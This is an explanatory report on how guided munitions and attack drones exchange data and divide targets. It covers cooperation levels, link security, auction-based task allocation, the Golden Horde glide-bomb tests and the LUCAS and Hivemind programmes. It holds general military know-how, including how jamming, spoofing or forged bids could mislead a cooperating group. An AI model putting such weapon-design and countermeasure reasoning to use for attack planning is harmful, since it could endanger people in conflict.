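# Communication between autonomous munitions: cooperation, cyber-security and robustness

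## What does it mean for weapons to communicate with each other?

A munition is a weapon that can be used only once, such as a missile, a glide bomb or an attack drone that blows itself up on its target. Most guided munitions follow their own instructions and have no information about the others, even when a crew launches many together. Some newer ones carry radios to exchange data in flight and software that changes what each munition does based on the data it receives. Governments and manufacturers call them cooperative missiles, collaborative weapons or swarming munitions, but these terms have no fixed definitions.

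*It's Good for Missiles to Talk* (2022), a call for research proposals from the UK's Defence and Security Accelerator, defines cooperative missiles as those that communicate with each other, share awareness of the situation and organise themselves to achieve a common objective. A weapon can have some of these abilities without the others. The phrase "drone swarm" covers both radios that pass on a pilot's commands and software that works out which missile goes where, although these are very different capabilities.

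### Munitions and their links

A loitering munition can wait or search over an area before it attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems Programs* (2026) uses "loitering munitions" as another name for small one-way attack drones, but some one-way drones, such as the Iranian Shahed-136, do not loiter. According to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*, the Shahed-136 flies a route that its crew loads before launch and generally cannot receive a new one. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, does loiter. It cruises over an area until it detects a radar, then dives on the radar. Bode and Watts (2023) list Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine among the recent wars in which armed forces have used loitering munitions.

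A data link is a radio connection that carries digital messages, such as positions, images or commands. The familiar kind connects a munition to the aircraft, ship or crew that launched it. When Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) began a project on cooperative missiles in 2021, its missiles could communicate with the launch platform but not with each other, according to one of its scientists in Dstl's *£3.5-million investment for smarter missile systems*.

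A link between two munitions is harder to build than one between a munition and its launcher. A launcher can carry a large antenna and plenty of electrical power, and the person beside it may notice when something looks wrong. A link between two missiles has none of these advantages at either end. According to the Defence and Security Accelerator, a flight lasts from tens to thousands of seconds, buildings get in the way of low-flying missiles, speed brings heat and vibration, and there is little room, weight or power to spare. Since each missile flies only one mission, its parts also have to be cheap. The connection therefore carries little data and does not last long. Similar constraints shaped Assured Intent Messaging, a British standard for instructions between sensors, drones and missiles, which Dstl tested in Texas in March 2026 (Dstl, 2026). Its messages are deliberately small and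 go only to the systems that need them.

Links to a launcher form a hub-and-spoke network, so if the launcher fails, every link fails. Munitions can instead form a mesh network, in which each member can relay messages for the others, so no single path is essential.

### Three levels of cooperation

Weapons can attack in large numbers without cooperating. In June 2025 Iran sent more than 100 drones towards Israel, and Scientific American reported that they could not adjust their course to what was happening around them. Their effect came from crowding the radar screens. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) give a peaceful example in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute. In the drone light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics, an outside computer commanded each of the 1,218 drones. They argue that such a show looks collective but involves no collaboration. They reserve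 "swarm" for robots that coordinate their actions towards a goal, though they acknowledge that the term has no settled definition. Some of the experts they cite would accept a swarm of two, while others want at least 40.

The purpose of the messages is therefore a better guide to cooperation than the number of drones, and by that measure cooperation has three levels.

**Level 1 is relaying signals for a human operator.** A drone behind a hill cannot receive its pilot's signal directly, so a second drone in clear view of both passes the commands forward and the video back. The pilot still makes the decisions. Russia's mesh-linked attack drones are at this level.

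**Level 2 is sharing sensor data.** Each munition transmits what it has detected, and the others use it as if their own sensors had found it. The Defence and Security Accelerator wants this mainly because of the seeker, the part of a missile that finds and follows the target and often its most expensive component. Several cheap seekers looking from different directions might together spot a target further away than one costly seeker could, and be harder to fool with camouflage. Missiles could also share navigation data when jamming (interference that drowns out a wanted signal) stops some of their satellite receivers from working.

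**Level 3 is task allocation,** in which software on board the munitions assigns a task to each one. In the US Air Force's Golden Horde trials of 2021, four bombs exchanged data to determine which would hit which target. The arms manufacturer BAE Systems describes a hypothetical case in which an aircraft releases a dozen bombs at one target. When new intelligence arrives, the bombs split into three groups of four, one for the original target and one for each of two others.

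At Level 3, people can still choose the targets. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe an arrangement in which a person picks the target and authorises the attack, and the group decides only which member should carry it out, based on factors such as distance and payload. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports that drones in Ukraine running software from the company Swarmer have decided among themselves, after launch, when to attack. The company says humans approve the strikes.

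Members of a group can also coordinate without radio traffic. Fish in a school react to their neighbours' movements, and players who know the same play can predict where a teammate will be. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli class both as implicit communication. This conveys far less than radio, but it matters for munitions because it still works when radio fails.

### What militaries gain, and what they risk

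Armed forces have usually improved missiles one at a time, with a better seeker or better navigation. Britain is interested in cooperation between missiles because it expects this approach to stop yielding worthwhile gains. The Defence and Security Accelerator foresees defences that force launch aircraft to stay further back, targets hidden among buildings and trees, and degraded or absent satellite navigation. It hopes that simpler missiles can work together to do what a single sophisticated missile cannot.

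One benefit of communication is that the surviving munitions can compensate for losses by reassigning targets. In a hypothetical attack by six munitions on three targets, the defences have an even chance of stopping any given munition. Without communication, the planner assigns two munitions to each target before launch. Each target then has a 75 per cent chance of being hit, and the chance of hitting all three is about 42 per cent. If the survivors could detect losses and reassign the targets, any three survivors would be enough, and the chance would rise to about 66 per cent without any improvement to the individual munitions. This example overstates the benefit because it assumes a perfect link and that all losses happen early enough to correct.

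The same exchange of data avoids waste, since without it two munitions may attack one vehicle while another drives away. It also lets a group time its arrivals. Munitions can arrive together, so that defenders face more weapons than they can engage at once, or in sequence, so that later ones can attack targets that earlier ones missed. Communication also allows one operator to manage several drones. If civilians enter the area after launch, a warning could pass through the group and let a human operator abort the attack.

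However, every link also gives an attacker a way in. A munition with no radio link to its neighbours may miss, but an attacker can't mislead it through them. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli warn that explicit communication in a military setting is exposed to jamming, hacking and spoofing (sending a false signal that the receiver takes as real). The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, lists jamming, spoofing, cyber-attack and degraded communications among the causes of weapon failure.

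The harm a bad message can do depends on the level of cooperation. If a relay breaks, the operator loses a picture or a command. When munitions share sensor data, one munition's false detection can spread to the others. When software divides the tasks among them, a false report that a target is already destroyed could call off an attack, and a false report of a new target could redirect one.

Some problems arise without any enemy interference. Straight Arrow News reports that early missions with the Swarmer software overloaded their own networks. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also found no general method for predicting how a whole group will behave from the rules that each member follows.

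### Four properties of a link

Security engineers break the question "is this link safe?" into several narrower ones. Four properties matter here.

Availability means that messages get through when the members need them. It fails, for example, when a text won't send from a packed stadium even though the phone works and there is a network. For munitions, the usual cause of such a failure is jamming. A munition that loses its link then follows its fallback behaviour, which is whatever its designers have set it to do in that situation.

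Integrity means that a message arrives as its sender wrote it. If a builder emails an invoice and a thief changes the account number on the way, the customer pays the bill into the wrong account. In a message between munitions, the altered figure might be a target's position.

Authenticity means that a message comes from whoever it appears to come from. A text that appears to be from your bank but was written by a stranger is not authentic. An attacker can make up such a message without tampering with a real one, and a munition that accepts it has in effect let an outsider into the group.

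Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the messages. A message can arrive correctly and still not be confidential, as when a train passenger reads a card number aloud to a shop over the phone. A defender who can read the messages within a group of munitions may learn where the group is heading in time to move.

Encryption protects confidentiality by scrambling a message so that only holders of the key can read it. Authentication protects integrity and authenticity by checking that a message comes from a holder of the right key and that nobody has altered it. Neither does much for availability, since a jammer can block a message without reading or forging it. A link with all four properties can still carry false information. If a decoy fools one munition's sensor, the munition will report the decoy to the group in a message that is secret, intact, authenticated and on time.

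### Scripted rules and learned policies

The software that acts on these messages can follow scripted rules, in which programmers state what to do in each situation, or a learned policy, which is trained to map what a munition observes and the messages it receives to an action. A learned policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A training program runs the network through many attempts, usually in simulation, and adjusts the numbers so that higher-scoring actions become more likely. When several agents learn this way in a shared environment, the technique is called multi-agent reinforcement learning.

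An engineer can predict how a scripted rule will respond to a given message by reading the rule, but mostly has to test a learned policy to find out. However, a learned policy may cope with situations that no programmer anticipated.

A group can cooperate without any learning. The classic demonstration is the "boids" model, which the computer graphics researcher Craig Reynolds published in 1987. Each simulated bird follows three rules: stay close to the others, avoid bumping into them, and match their speed. Together they form a convincing flock, though no rule describes one. Simple rules can also divide tasks. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli mention groups in which the robot with the lowest tail number takes over if the controlling robot is lost. They also describe robots that carry a library of ready-made behaviours, such as searching and tracking, from which a human selects. Similarly, BAE Systems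 says its collaborative weapons work from a "playbook", the set of "plays" available to a group. Plays are group behaviours that commanders have bounded in advance with rules of engagement.

Weapons can also use machine learning without cooperating, so it is impossible to tell from the label "AI-powered" whether a weapon cooperates. In Operation Spiderweb, on June 1, 2025, Ukraine launched 117 quadcopters at Russian air bases. They carried software trained on images of bombers, for use if the pilot's signal failed, but Scientific American cites them as an example of drones that did not communicate with one another.

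Scripted rules do not guarantee predictable behavior either. The path of a flock of boids is hard to foresee even though each boid is simple. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli make the same point about robots that coordinate only by reacting to each other.

### Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons

How munitions cooperate is a separate question from who chooses their targets. The most widely cited definitions for target selection come from the US Department of Defense. It calls a weapon system autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator, even if a supervisor can step in and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a type of tank does not.

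The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is partly a matter of policy. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can reportedly carry out an entire mission alone. Its users have kept the final decision to attack for a human operator, which makes it semi-autonomous in practice. The terms were under review in July 2026, after the White House told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

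Any combination of autonomy and cooperation is possible. The Harpy, which picks its own radar targets, is arguably autonomous and needs no partner. Four bombs that divide four targets from an operator's list among themselves work at level 3 and are semi-autonomous. In 2024, ten Ukrainian drones flew to a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) relays the drone maker's account that humans selected the area and AI identified the targets. If that account is correct, the drones were autonomous whether or not they exchanged messages.

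Cooperation makes it harder to distinguish semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones. BAE Systems says that its collaborative weapons count as semi-autonomous because people set the rules in advance. That is convincing when the bombs divide up targets that an operator has already picked, but less so in the company's own example of four bombs diverting to a "newly-identified target", unless a person identified it. Just Security raises a similar difficulty with the example of a brigade that launches a swarm at a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. If the munitions then search for single tanks nearby, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander selected.

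## How does a group of munitions divide its tasks?

Munitions share out targets using software and electronics that work in five layers: sensing, radio, shared picture, task allocation and guidance. Each layer uses the output of the one before.

The seeker and the navigation receivers handle sensing. Their processed output is usually a short report, such as a probable truck at a given position and time, with the position's margin of error in metres. The radio sends this report to the other munitions, directly or through a relay.

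Each munition merges the reports it receives with its own to form the shared picture, which lists the targets, the members still flying and what each of them is doing. Every member holds its own copy, and the copies differ whenever a report arrives late or not at all. Merging is difficult because two munitions that detect one truck from different sides will report slightly different positions, and the software has to work out whether there are one or two trucks. If it gets this wrong, the group may send two munitions to one truck, or ignore one of two trucks parked together.

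Task allocation uses the picture to decide which member does what, and guidance then steers each munition to its assigned target. The allocation software also needs an estimate from guidance of how far each glide bomb can still fly, because a glide bomb has no engine and cannot regain the height it loses in a turn.

Errors pass from each layer to the next, so if a decoy enters the shared picture, the group can assign a munition to it and steer that munition there accurately.

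### One leader or none

Task allocation is easier to follow in an example without weapons. Three survey vehicles have to map three flooded areas, one each. Software scores how well each vehicle could map each area, based on factors such as distance and battery charge.

| Vehicle | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 1 |

A simple method is to take the highest score in the table, cross out that vehicle and that task, and repeat. The highest score is A's 9, so A gets task 1. The highest remaining score is C's 6 for task 2, which leaves B with task 3 and a score of 4. The total is 19, the highest of the six possible ways to give each vehicle one task. A is nearly as good at task 2 as at task 1, but giving A task 2 and B task 1 would leave C with task 3 and reduce the total to 16.

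One option is to have a leader do this calculation. If A is the leader, B and C send it their scores, and A works out the plan and sends back the orders. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, note that a central planner can optimise the whole plan at once, but that it concentrates communication, computing and authority in one place. If A breaks down before it sends the orders, none of the munitions has a task. A group can have a rule for replacing its leader, such as the lowest-tail-number rule in the previous section, but the others still have to determine whether the leader has failed or is only out of range. If they get this wrong, the group may end up with two leaders.

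Alternatively, every member can have a copy of the leader's software. The survey *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a way to remove the single point of failure. If all three vehicles start with the same table, they reach the same answer and none has to send orders.

Problems arise when the tables differ. Suppose A has just moved closer to task 1, which raised its score from 6 to 9, but B missed the message. In B's table, the highest score is its own 8 for task 1, so B goes there. A and C have the correct table, so A also goes to task 1 and C goes to task 2. Two vehicles map the same area and nobody does task 3, even though every vehicle calculated correctly.

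The members could exchange messages until their pictures of the situation match before calculating a plan. This can take many messages, often about differences that would not have changed the plan. *Consensus-based auctions for decentralized task assignment* (Brunet, 2008), an MIT thesis, describes another approach, in which the members agree on the assignment even if their pictures of the situation differ.

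### Allocation by auction

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presents two algorithms for dividing tasks by auction. The consensus-based auction algorithm gives each vehicle one task, and the consensus-based bundle algorithm can give each vehicle several. A bid is a vehicle's score for a task. There is no auctioneer, so each vehicle keeps its own list of the highest bid it has received for each task and which vehicle made it.

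In the survey example, A bids 9 for task 1, B bids 8 for task 1 and C bids 6 for task 2. They then exchange lists. B's list now shows A's bid of 9, so B gives up task 1 and looks for a task where its score beats the highest bid. Its score of 3 for task 2 is lower than C's bid of 6, but nobody has bid for task 3, so B bids 4 and takes it. The next exchange changes nothing, so the auction ends. The plan is the same as before, with a total of 19, but no vehicle needed the whole table.

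B's out-of-date information about A no longer matters, because A calculates its own bid and sends it. The vehicles also do not all need to be in direct contact. If A and B are out of range of each other but both can reach C, C passes A's bid on to B, which takes one more exchange.

Inaccurate information can still lead to a worse division of tasks. Suppose B misjudges its own position and calculates its score for task 1 as 10 instead of 8. B now wins task 1, A takes task 2 with a bid of 7, and C is left with task 3. The vehicles agree and no task is duplicated, but the true total score is 16 instead of 19. Choi and colleagues showed that their algorithms produce conflict-free plans even when the vehicles have different information, but those plans may still be poor. An attacker who could forge a high bid could cause the same loss deliberately.

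In the bundle algorithm, each vehicle builds an ordered list of tasks, up to a set length. It repeatedly adds the task that contributes most to its score, given the tasks already on its list. *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems* (2026), which applies the algorithm to satellites, explains that the vehicles do this without communicating, so their lists often overlap. They then exchange messages to remove the overlaps. If a vehicle loses a task, it also gives up the tasks after that one on its list, because it scored them assuming it would do the lost task first.

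A munition can strike only once, so the one-task version more closely resembles an attack. The bundle version resembles the problem of loitering munitions that have to search several areas before they attack.

### What the 50 per cent guarantee covers

Choi and colleagues also proved that the plan's total score is always at least 50 per cent of the best possible total, a result restated in *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026).

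An example with two vehicles comes close to that limit. Vehicle A scores 10 for task 1 and 9 for task 2, while B scores 9 for task 1 and 0 for task 2. A wins task 1 with the highest bid, which leaves B with a task it cannot do, so the total is 10. Swapping the tasks would give a total of 18, so the auction achieves about 56 per cent of the best result.

When each vehicle takes one task, the auction's total value is at least half that of the best plan. Each time the auction gives a task to a vehicle, it rules out at most two assignments in the best plan, the one that used the same vehicle and the one that used the same task. Neither can be worth more than the winning bid, or the auction would have chosen it first, so together they are worth at most twice that bid.

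The guarantee depends on several assumptions. One is diminishing marginal gain, which *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (2024) explains to mean that a task must not become more valuable because the vehicle already has other tasks. This is often reasonable, but two flooded areas side by side at the end of a long road can violate it, because a vehicle that has driven to the first area needs almost no extra travel to reach the second. The algorithm may then do less than half as well as the best possible assignment, or the bidding may never settle.

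The messages also have to get through, and the situation has to stay the same until the bidding finishes. The bids have to be accurate too, because the guarantee applies to totals that the vehicles calculate from their own scores. If those scores are wrong, the plan may be worth much less than half as much as the best possible plan.

The score also has to measure what the operator wants. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm* reports that the standard scoring does not suit the goal of minimising total distance travelled. The basic algorithm also assigns each task to only one member, but researchers have extended it to cover tasks that need two, according to the 2025 survey.

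Later work improved on the 50 per cent figure. *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets* describes an algorithm that guarantees 63 per cent when extra tasks bring diminishing gains and never lower the total score. If extra tasks can lower the total, the guarantee is 37 per cent. These figures are all worst cases. In the survey example, the auction found the best plan.

### How allocation copes with lost messages

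If A's bid of 9 never reaches B, both vehicles keep task 1, which is the duplication the auction was meant to prevent. Lott and Honary used simulations to test how much such losses matter. They compared six allocation methods, including an asynchronous version of the bundle algorithm, in which members do not have to bid in step. In the main trials, four simulated robots had to visit ten targets on a grid of 19 by 19 squares. They ran each method on the same 500 layouts under 25 communication conditions. Communication was perfect in one condition, and in the others messages were lost at random, in bursts or more often as distance increased. A robot that did not receive the message that another had reached a target might go there too.

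In a separate trial, the robots had to agree on a complete plan for ten targets before they moved. Only two methods, HIPC and DMCHBA, produced usable, stable plans in every condition. In HIPC, each robot predicts what its teammates will do and uses messages to correct the predictions. In DMCHBA, each robot solves the whole matching problem itself. The asynchronous bundle algorithm was among the methods that became unreliable as communication got worse.

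DMCHBA did so well even though it is close to giving every member a copy of the leader's software. One likely reason is that the robots all started with the same list of stationary targets, so their pictures of the situation could differ less than those of munitions looking for vehicles that drive away.

No method was best on every measure. When messages went missing, HIPC had the lowest average total travel, at about 67 steps. DMCHBA and DGA, a method that evolves complete team plans by trial and error, had the lowest averages for the longest route, which determines when the job is finished. Both averaged between 24 and 25 steps. But even with perfect communication, DGA needed a median of 1.35 seconds of computing to settle a ten-target plan, which is a long time for a munition that may fly for only tens of seconds. DMCHBA needed about 5 milliseconds.

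Planning further ahead can also make a group perform worse. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026) found that when messages are lost, longer task lists can leave the group with more outdated commitments to resolve. For some methods, total travel was lowest when robots planned only two tasks ahead. One method, HIPC, still benefited from longer lists, perhaps because its robots depend less on receiving every message.

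### Golden Horde and its playbook

Those results come from simulated robots. The best-documented case with real munitions is Golden Horde, a US Air Force programme that dropped cooperating glide bombs in three tests between December 2020 and May 2021.

The programme dates from 2019, by which time the Air Force had cancelled Gray Wolf, a project to develop a new missile. The War Zone's *USAF Wants To Network Its Precision Munitions Together* judged that connecting existing weapons looked less risky than building new ones. An Air Force general also pointed to the April 2018 cruise missile strikes on chemical weapons sites in Syria, which had succeeded because of extensive planning. Weapons that could adjust to each other in flight might need less planning.

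The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) chose the Small Diameter Bomb, an unpowered glide bomb made by Boeing that the Air Force already had in large numbers. AFRL's contractors added a seeker that detects GPS jammers, a mesh radio and a processor for the cooperation software. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI) supplied the software, which it had first developed for powered drones. According to GTRI's *Collaborative Weapons Work Together to Respond to Changing Conditions* (2021), the engineers had to adapt it because a gliding bomb does not keep a constant speed or height and cannot change course as often as a powered drone. Before giving a bomb a new target, the software had to check that the bomb could still reach it.

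The group had no leader. Every bomb ran the same software, so the group could finish the mission even if it lost some members. Pete Crump, who led GTRI's work on the software, described the system as "completely decentralized, so everybody kind of does everything".

The bombs used a method called play calling, which restricted them to the plays in their playbook, even if the software calculated that something else would work better. AFRL's *Golden Horde Colosseum*, a fact sheet on the programme, compares this to American football. Each player learns a set of plays beforehand, including everyone else's role and position, so a short call is enough to set the whole team moving. If the opponents line up in an unexpected way, the team can switch to another play. In Golden Horde, preset conditions switched each play on or off.

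Mission planners also loaded rules of engagement before launch. These set which actions the bombs could take and what they should do if they found no acceptable option. AFRL called the bombs semi-autonomous because a person had selected the possible targets during planning.

A playbook makes a group easier to test because engineers can examine each play separately. It could also restrict a learned policy to choosing among approved plays. But a playbook does not correct bad information, so if the group's picture of the situation is wrong, it may carry out an approved play against the wrong object.

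The published accounts explain the plays but not the calculation that matched bombs to targets. Nothing in them suggests that Golden Horde used any of the algorithms described above.

### The three flight tests

In the first test, on December 15, 2020, an F-16 fighter dropped two bombs. AFRL (2021) reported that the bombs connected to each other by radio and their seekers detected a GPS jammer. The jammer was not the highest-priority target under the rules of engagement, so the bombs worked together to identify the two targets that ranked highest. However, because the weapon software was loaded incorrectly, the bombs' navigation systems never received the commands to steer to those targets, and both bombs hit a failsafe location instead.

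Every layer from sensing to task allocation worked, but the result did not reach guidance. Scott reported in *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration*, an article for the defence publisher Janes, that the updates failed to pass between the two weapons. AFRL's account places the fault inside each bomb, and it is more likely to be right because AFRL's own team traced the fault. The cause was an ordinary installation mistake, unrelated to the difficulty of cooperation. The fallback behaviour also worked, since bombs with no new target went to a place that the planners had chosen.

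GTRI says that extensive simulation came before the flight tests. The mistake got through anyway.

The team then fixed the software and tested it in hardware-in-the-loop simulations, which connect real electronics to a simulated flight. On February 19, 2021, an F-16 dropped four bombs. This time, according to AFRL (2021), the bombs detected a target that appeared during the mission, divided several targets among themselves and timed their strikes to coincide.

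The third test took place on May 25, 2021, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Two F-16s released six bombs, four from one aircraft and two from the other, and all six joined a radio network with a ground station, which sent them the position of a new high-priority target. According to GTRI, the bombs collectively selected which of them would attack it. Two bombs adjusted their paths to reach a single target at nearly the same time, while two others made synchronised strikes on separate targets. AFRL (2021) said that the timing software needed no changes to coordinate two bombs on one target.

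The message from the ground matters for human control because it means people could redirect the group after launch. It also connected the group to the outside, so its behaviour no longer depended only on the bombs' sensors and the instructions loaded before take-off.

These tests are good evidence that a small group of real glide bombs can share out targets in flight, but they provide much less evidence about how reliably it can do so. The Air Force dropped 12 bombs, and the first two missed their intended targets. Sprague (2021), in *AFRL, Defense Innovation Unit launch new phase of Golden Horde Vanguard program*, writes that the programme was interested in weapons that could operate with "severely degraded connectivity". But AFRL's announcements of the three flights do not mention any attempt to jam the radio link between the bombs. The jammer in the first test was a possible target, and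 it interfered with GPS. The announcements also do not describe a case in which the group lost a bomb and another took over its target, although the software was supposed to allow this.

### The move to simulation

In September 2020, before Golden Horde's first flight, Janes reported that Air Force officials were already debating whether to put the technology into a single weapon or make it a foundation for all future ones. After the first test, AFRL said it had no plans to put the technology into service on the Small Diameter Bomb.

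By March 2021 the laboratory had cancelled two further flight tests, one with cooperating decoys and one combining decoys and bombs. It focused instead on a simulation environment called the Colosseum, which would use digital twins (virtual copies of real weapons). Breaking Defense's *AFRL’s Golden Horde To Test Swarming Munitions In Digital ‘Colosseum’* (2021) quotes the laboratory's commander, Heather Pringle, as saying this would let more companies compete with their own versions of cooperative weapons.

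In June 2021 General Arnold Bunch, then head of Air Force Materiel Command, said that the Golden Horde flights had given engineers a technical baseline they could model, and that simulation was cheaper than using real munitions, aircraft and test ranges. He also said that the Air Force still wanted to find out what it would gain from the system. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Despite Golden Horde Success, USAF Not Ready to Make Technology Program*, he called the demonstration a success but ruled out making Golden Horde a regular acquisition programme for the time being.

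Simulation suits task allocation well because engineers can run a group through thousands of situations that would be too expensive to fly. But it reproduces only the problems that someone has built into it. The Colosseum's designers included hardware-in-the-loop tests and flights with substitute drones, which can catch some faults that don't appear in software alone.

The first competition, Operation Protovision, began in 2021 with eight teams. Six were companies, including Lockheed Martin and Shield AI, and the other two came from GTRI and AFRL. Sprague writes that the competitions would take place quarterly and that the winners would fly their software on drones in 2022.

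In May 2022 Kristen Baldwin, a senior Air Force technology official, told Congress that Golden Horde would move into acquisition in 2023, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. By November she was describing the programme as "coming to closure". The magazine's report of those remarks says that Golden Horde's lessons would go to the Colosseum and to a new programme for uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside fighters. She hoped the Colosseum would help engineers design cooperation into future weapons from the start.

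## How much do weapons in service cooperate today?

Golden Horde's bombs divided targets among themselves in 2021 but never entered service. For weapons used between 2024 and 2026, there is firm evidence from combat only of relaying signals (level 1). Sharing sensor data (level 2) has reached trials with a military unit in Ukraine. Several groups of drones have divided tasks (level 3) in live tests, and one Ukrainian system has reportedly done something similar in combat.

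The strongest evidence of cooperation is combat use in which the weapons cooperated, followed by live tests, then simulations, then statements by the maker. Combat use alone is not enough, because an attack drone that hits its target has a working engine, navigation system and warhead but may not have exchanged any messages in flight. A live test is weaker evidence when the only account of it comes from the company that sells the system.

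| System | Level of cooperation | Best evidence of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Shahed-136, an Iranian attack drone | None | None, despite heavy combat use |
| Russia's mesh-linked attack drones | 1 | Combat use |
| LUCAS, a US attack drone, as used against Iran | Unclear | An official's statement and photographs |
| V-BAT scout drone paired with a Ukrainian attack drone | 2 | Live test |
| Auterion's groups of small drones | Probably 2 | Live tests |
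| Golden Horde glide bombs | 3 | Live tests |
| Hivemind software on V-BAT and Hornet drones | 1 and 3 | Live test, described by the maker |
| Lockheed Martin's defensive drones | Probably 3 | Live test, described by the maker |
| Swarmer software in Ukraine | 3 | Reported combat use |
| Orchestrike for the SPEAR missile | 3 | Simulation with some real hardware |
| LUCAS with Hivemind | 3 | Maker's statement of what it plans |

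### Why a mass attack is not cooperation

Planners can make drones arrive together even if the drones have no radios. Suppose they send five drones at each of four buildings, on routes that bring all 20 in during the same minute. The attack looks coordinated on a defender's radar, but the planners did all the coordinating before launch. If the defences shoot down the five sent to one building, the other 15 continue to their own targets and that building survives. In a cooperative group, some of the 15 could divert to it. A practical test of cooperation is whether the loss of one drone, or a message from it, changes what another does.

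The basic Shahed-136 flies a preset route and does not cooperate with other munitions. Iran and Russia are working on versions that can respond more flexibly, including Russia's Geran drones. The weapon is dangerous even without cooperation. Shahed-136s hit the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet in Bahrain on February 28, 2026, according to The War Zone's *U.S. Military Has Used Long-Range Kamikaze Drones In Combat* (2026).

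Companies and journalists often use "swarm" for any large launch. In August 2026 the German manufacturer Rheinmetall showed a truck launcher that holds 18 loitering munitions. TechRadar's *German arms maker straps 18 kamikaze drones to a single moving truck* described the launcher as designed for "simultaneous swarm attacks". Rheinmetall tested launching a drone from the moving truck, but drones can be launched together without cooperating in flight.

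"Coordinated" is just as ambiguous. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) reports a live-fire demonstration with coordinated drone strikes. Soldiers can coordinate strikes by voice or timetable, so the drones may not have communicated with each other.

### LUCAS in combat

The Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, or LUCAS, is an American one-way attack drone that costs about $35,000. A US official told The War Zone that the military had obtained a Shahed and reverse-engineered it. US forces first used LUCAS in combat on February 28, 2026, launching the drones from the ground on the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran. The Pentagon did not disclose how many it used, what they hit or how much damage they did.

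LUCAS has more communications equipment than the basic Shahed. The same official said that its design allows for "autonomous coordination". According to OSMP, an online archive of munitions photographs, LUCAS drones can connect to each other through a mesh network. One of its photographs shows what appears to be a Starlink satellite antenna, a white square object wired to the drone.

A satellite link can reach an operator far beyond the horizon, while the mesh connects drones that have a clear line of sight to each other. Newdick (2026), in *U.S. Military's Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability*, explains that a few drones with satellite terminals could connect a whole group to its operator. This is level 1 cooperation, and it makes those few drones especially valuable, because if the defences shot them all down, the rest could still exchange messages but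 would lose contact with the operator.

The published facts don't establish whether LUCAS drones cooperated over Iran. Newdick writes that they fought without AI pilots. They may have relayed commands for one another, or each may have flown its own preset route. Their use in combat therefore shows that LUCAS works as an attack drone, but not that it works as a cooperative weapon.

### Adding Hivemind to LUCAS

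On May 19, 2026, Shield AI (2026), an American defence company, announced that the Pentagon had chosen its Hivemind software to make LUCAS drones work in groups. Hivemind acts as an AI pilot that can change a drone's route during the flight, avoid obstacles and coordinate with other drones, whereas an ordinary autopilot follows a planned route. One operator would command the whole group.

Shield AI says people remain in control of strike decisions, but also that Hivemind lets drones act "without human intervention". Its president, Brandon Tseng, reconciled the two claims by comparing the drones to a cruise missile, in that a person decides to strike and the software carries out the decision. As with BAE Systems' collaborative weapons, the comparison is less convincing if the group can take on new targets after launch.

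The company planned to demonstrate the system in the autumn of 2026. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Shield AI Tapped to Bring Hivemind to LUCAS Drone Program* reported that ten or more LUCAS drones would fly under one operator. Tseng wanted flight tests to start in July, but DefenseScoop noted that the company had not specified when the demonstration would happen. By early December neither Shield AI nor the Pentagon appeared to have announced a result. The demonstration may have been delayed or taken place without publicity, so cooperation between LUCAS drones can only be counted as planned for now.

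How the drones respond to failures will matter more than how many fly, because ten drones could fly in formation just by following preset routes. A more convincing demonstration would remove two of them in flight and test whether the other eight covered the most important targets, preferably while the radio link was under attack.

Hivemind has already coordinated other drones. In a 2026 test in Oklahoma, it coordinated Shield AI's V-BAT vertical take-off drones and Hornet attack drones from the European company Destinus. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* reports that they flew as one formation, linked by a mesh network, and adapted to new information. A Ukrainian summary of that report, InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026), adds that a V-BAT relayed communications between the ground station and the Hornets, and that the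 software reassigned targets between drones in flight. If so, the test combined levels 1 and 3. However, both accounts derive from Shield AI's own announcement.

*First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, November 2026) reported that Hivemind had also flown several uncrewed combat aircraft together. These aircraft are reusable jets with far more room and electrical power than a $35,000 drone. Their flight is evidence that the software can coordinate aircraft, but not that it can do so with the radios and processors that fit in a cheap munition.

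Shield AI has sent Ukraine hundreds of AI pilots for one-way attack drones. Tseng told Newdick that one in ten of these drones used to hit its target and that ten in ten now do. Even if the figures are right, they are not evidence of cooperation, because a drone can reach its target alone.

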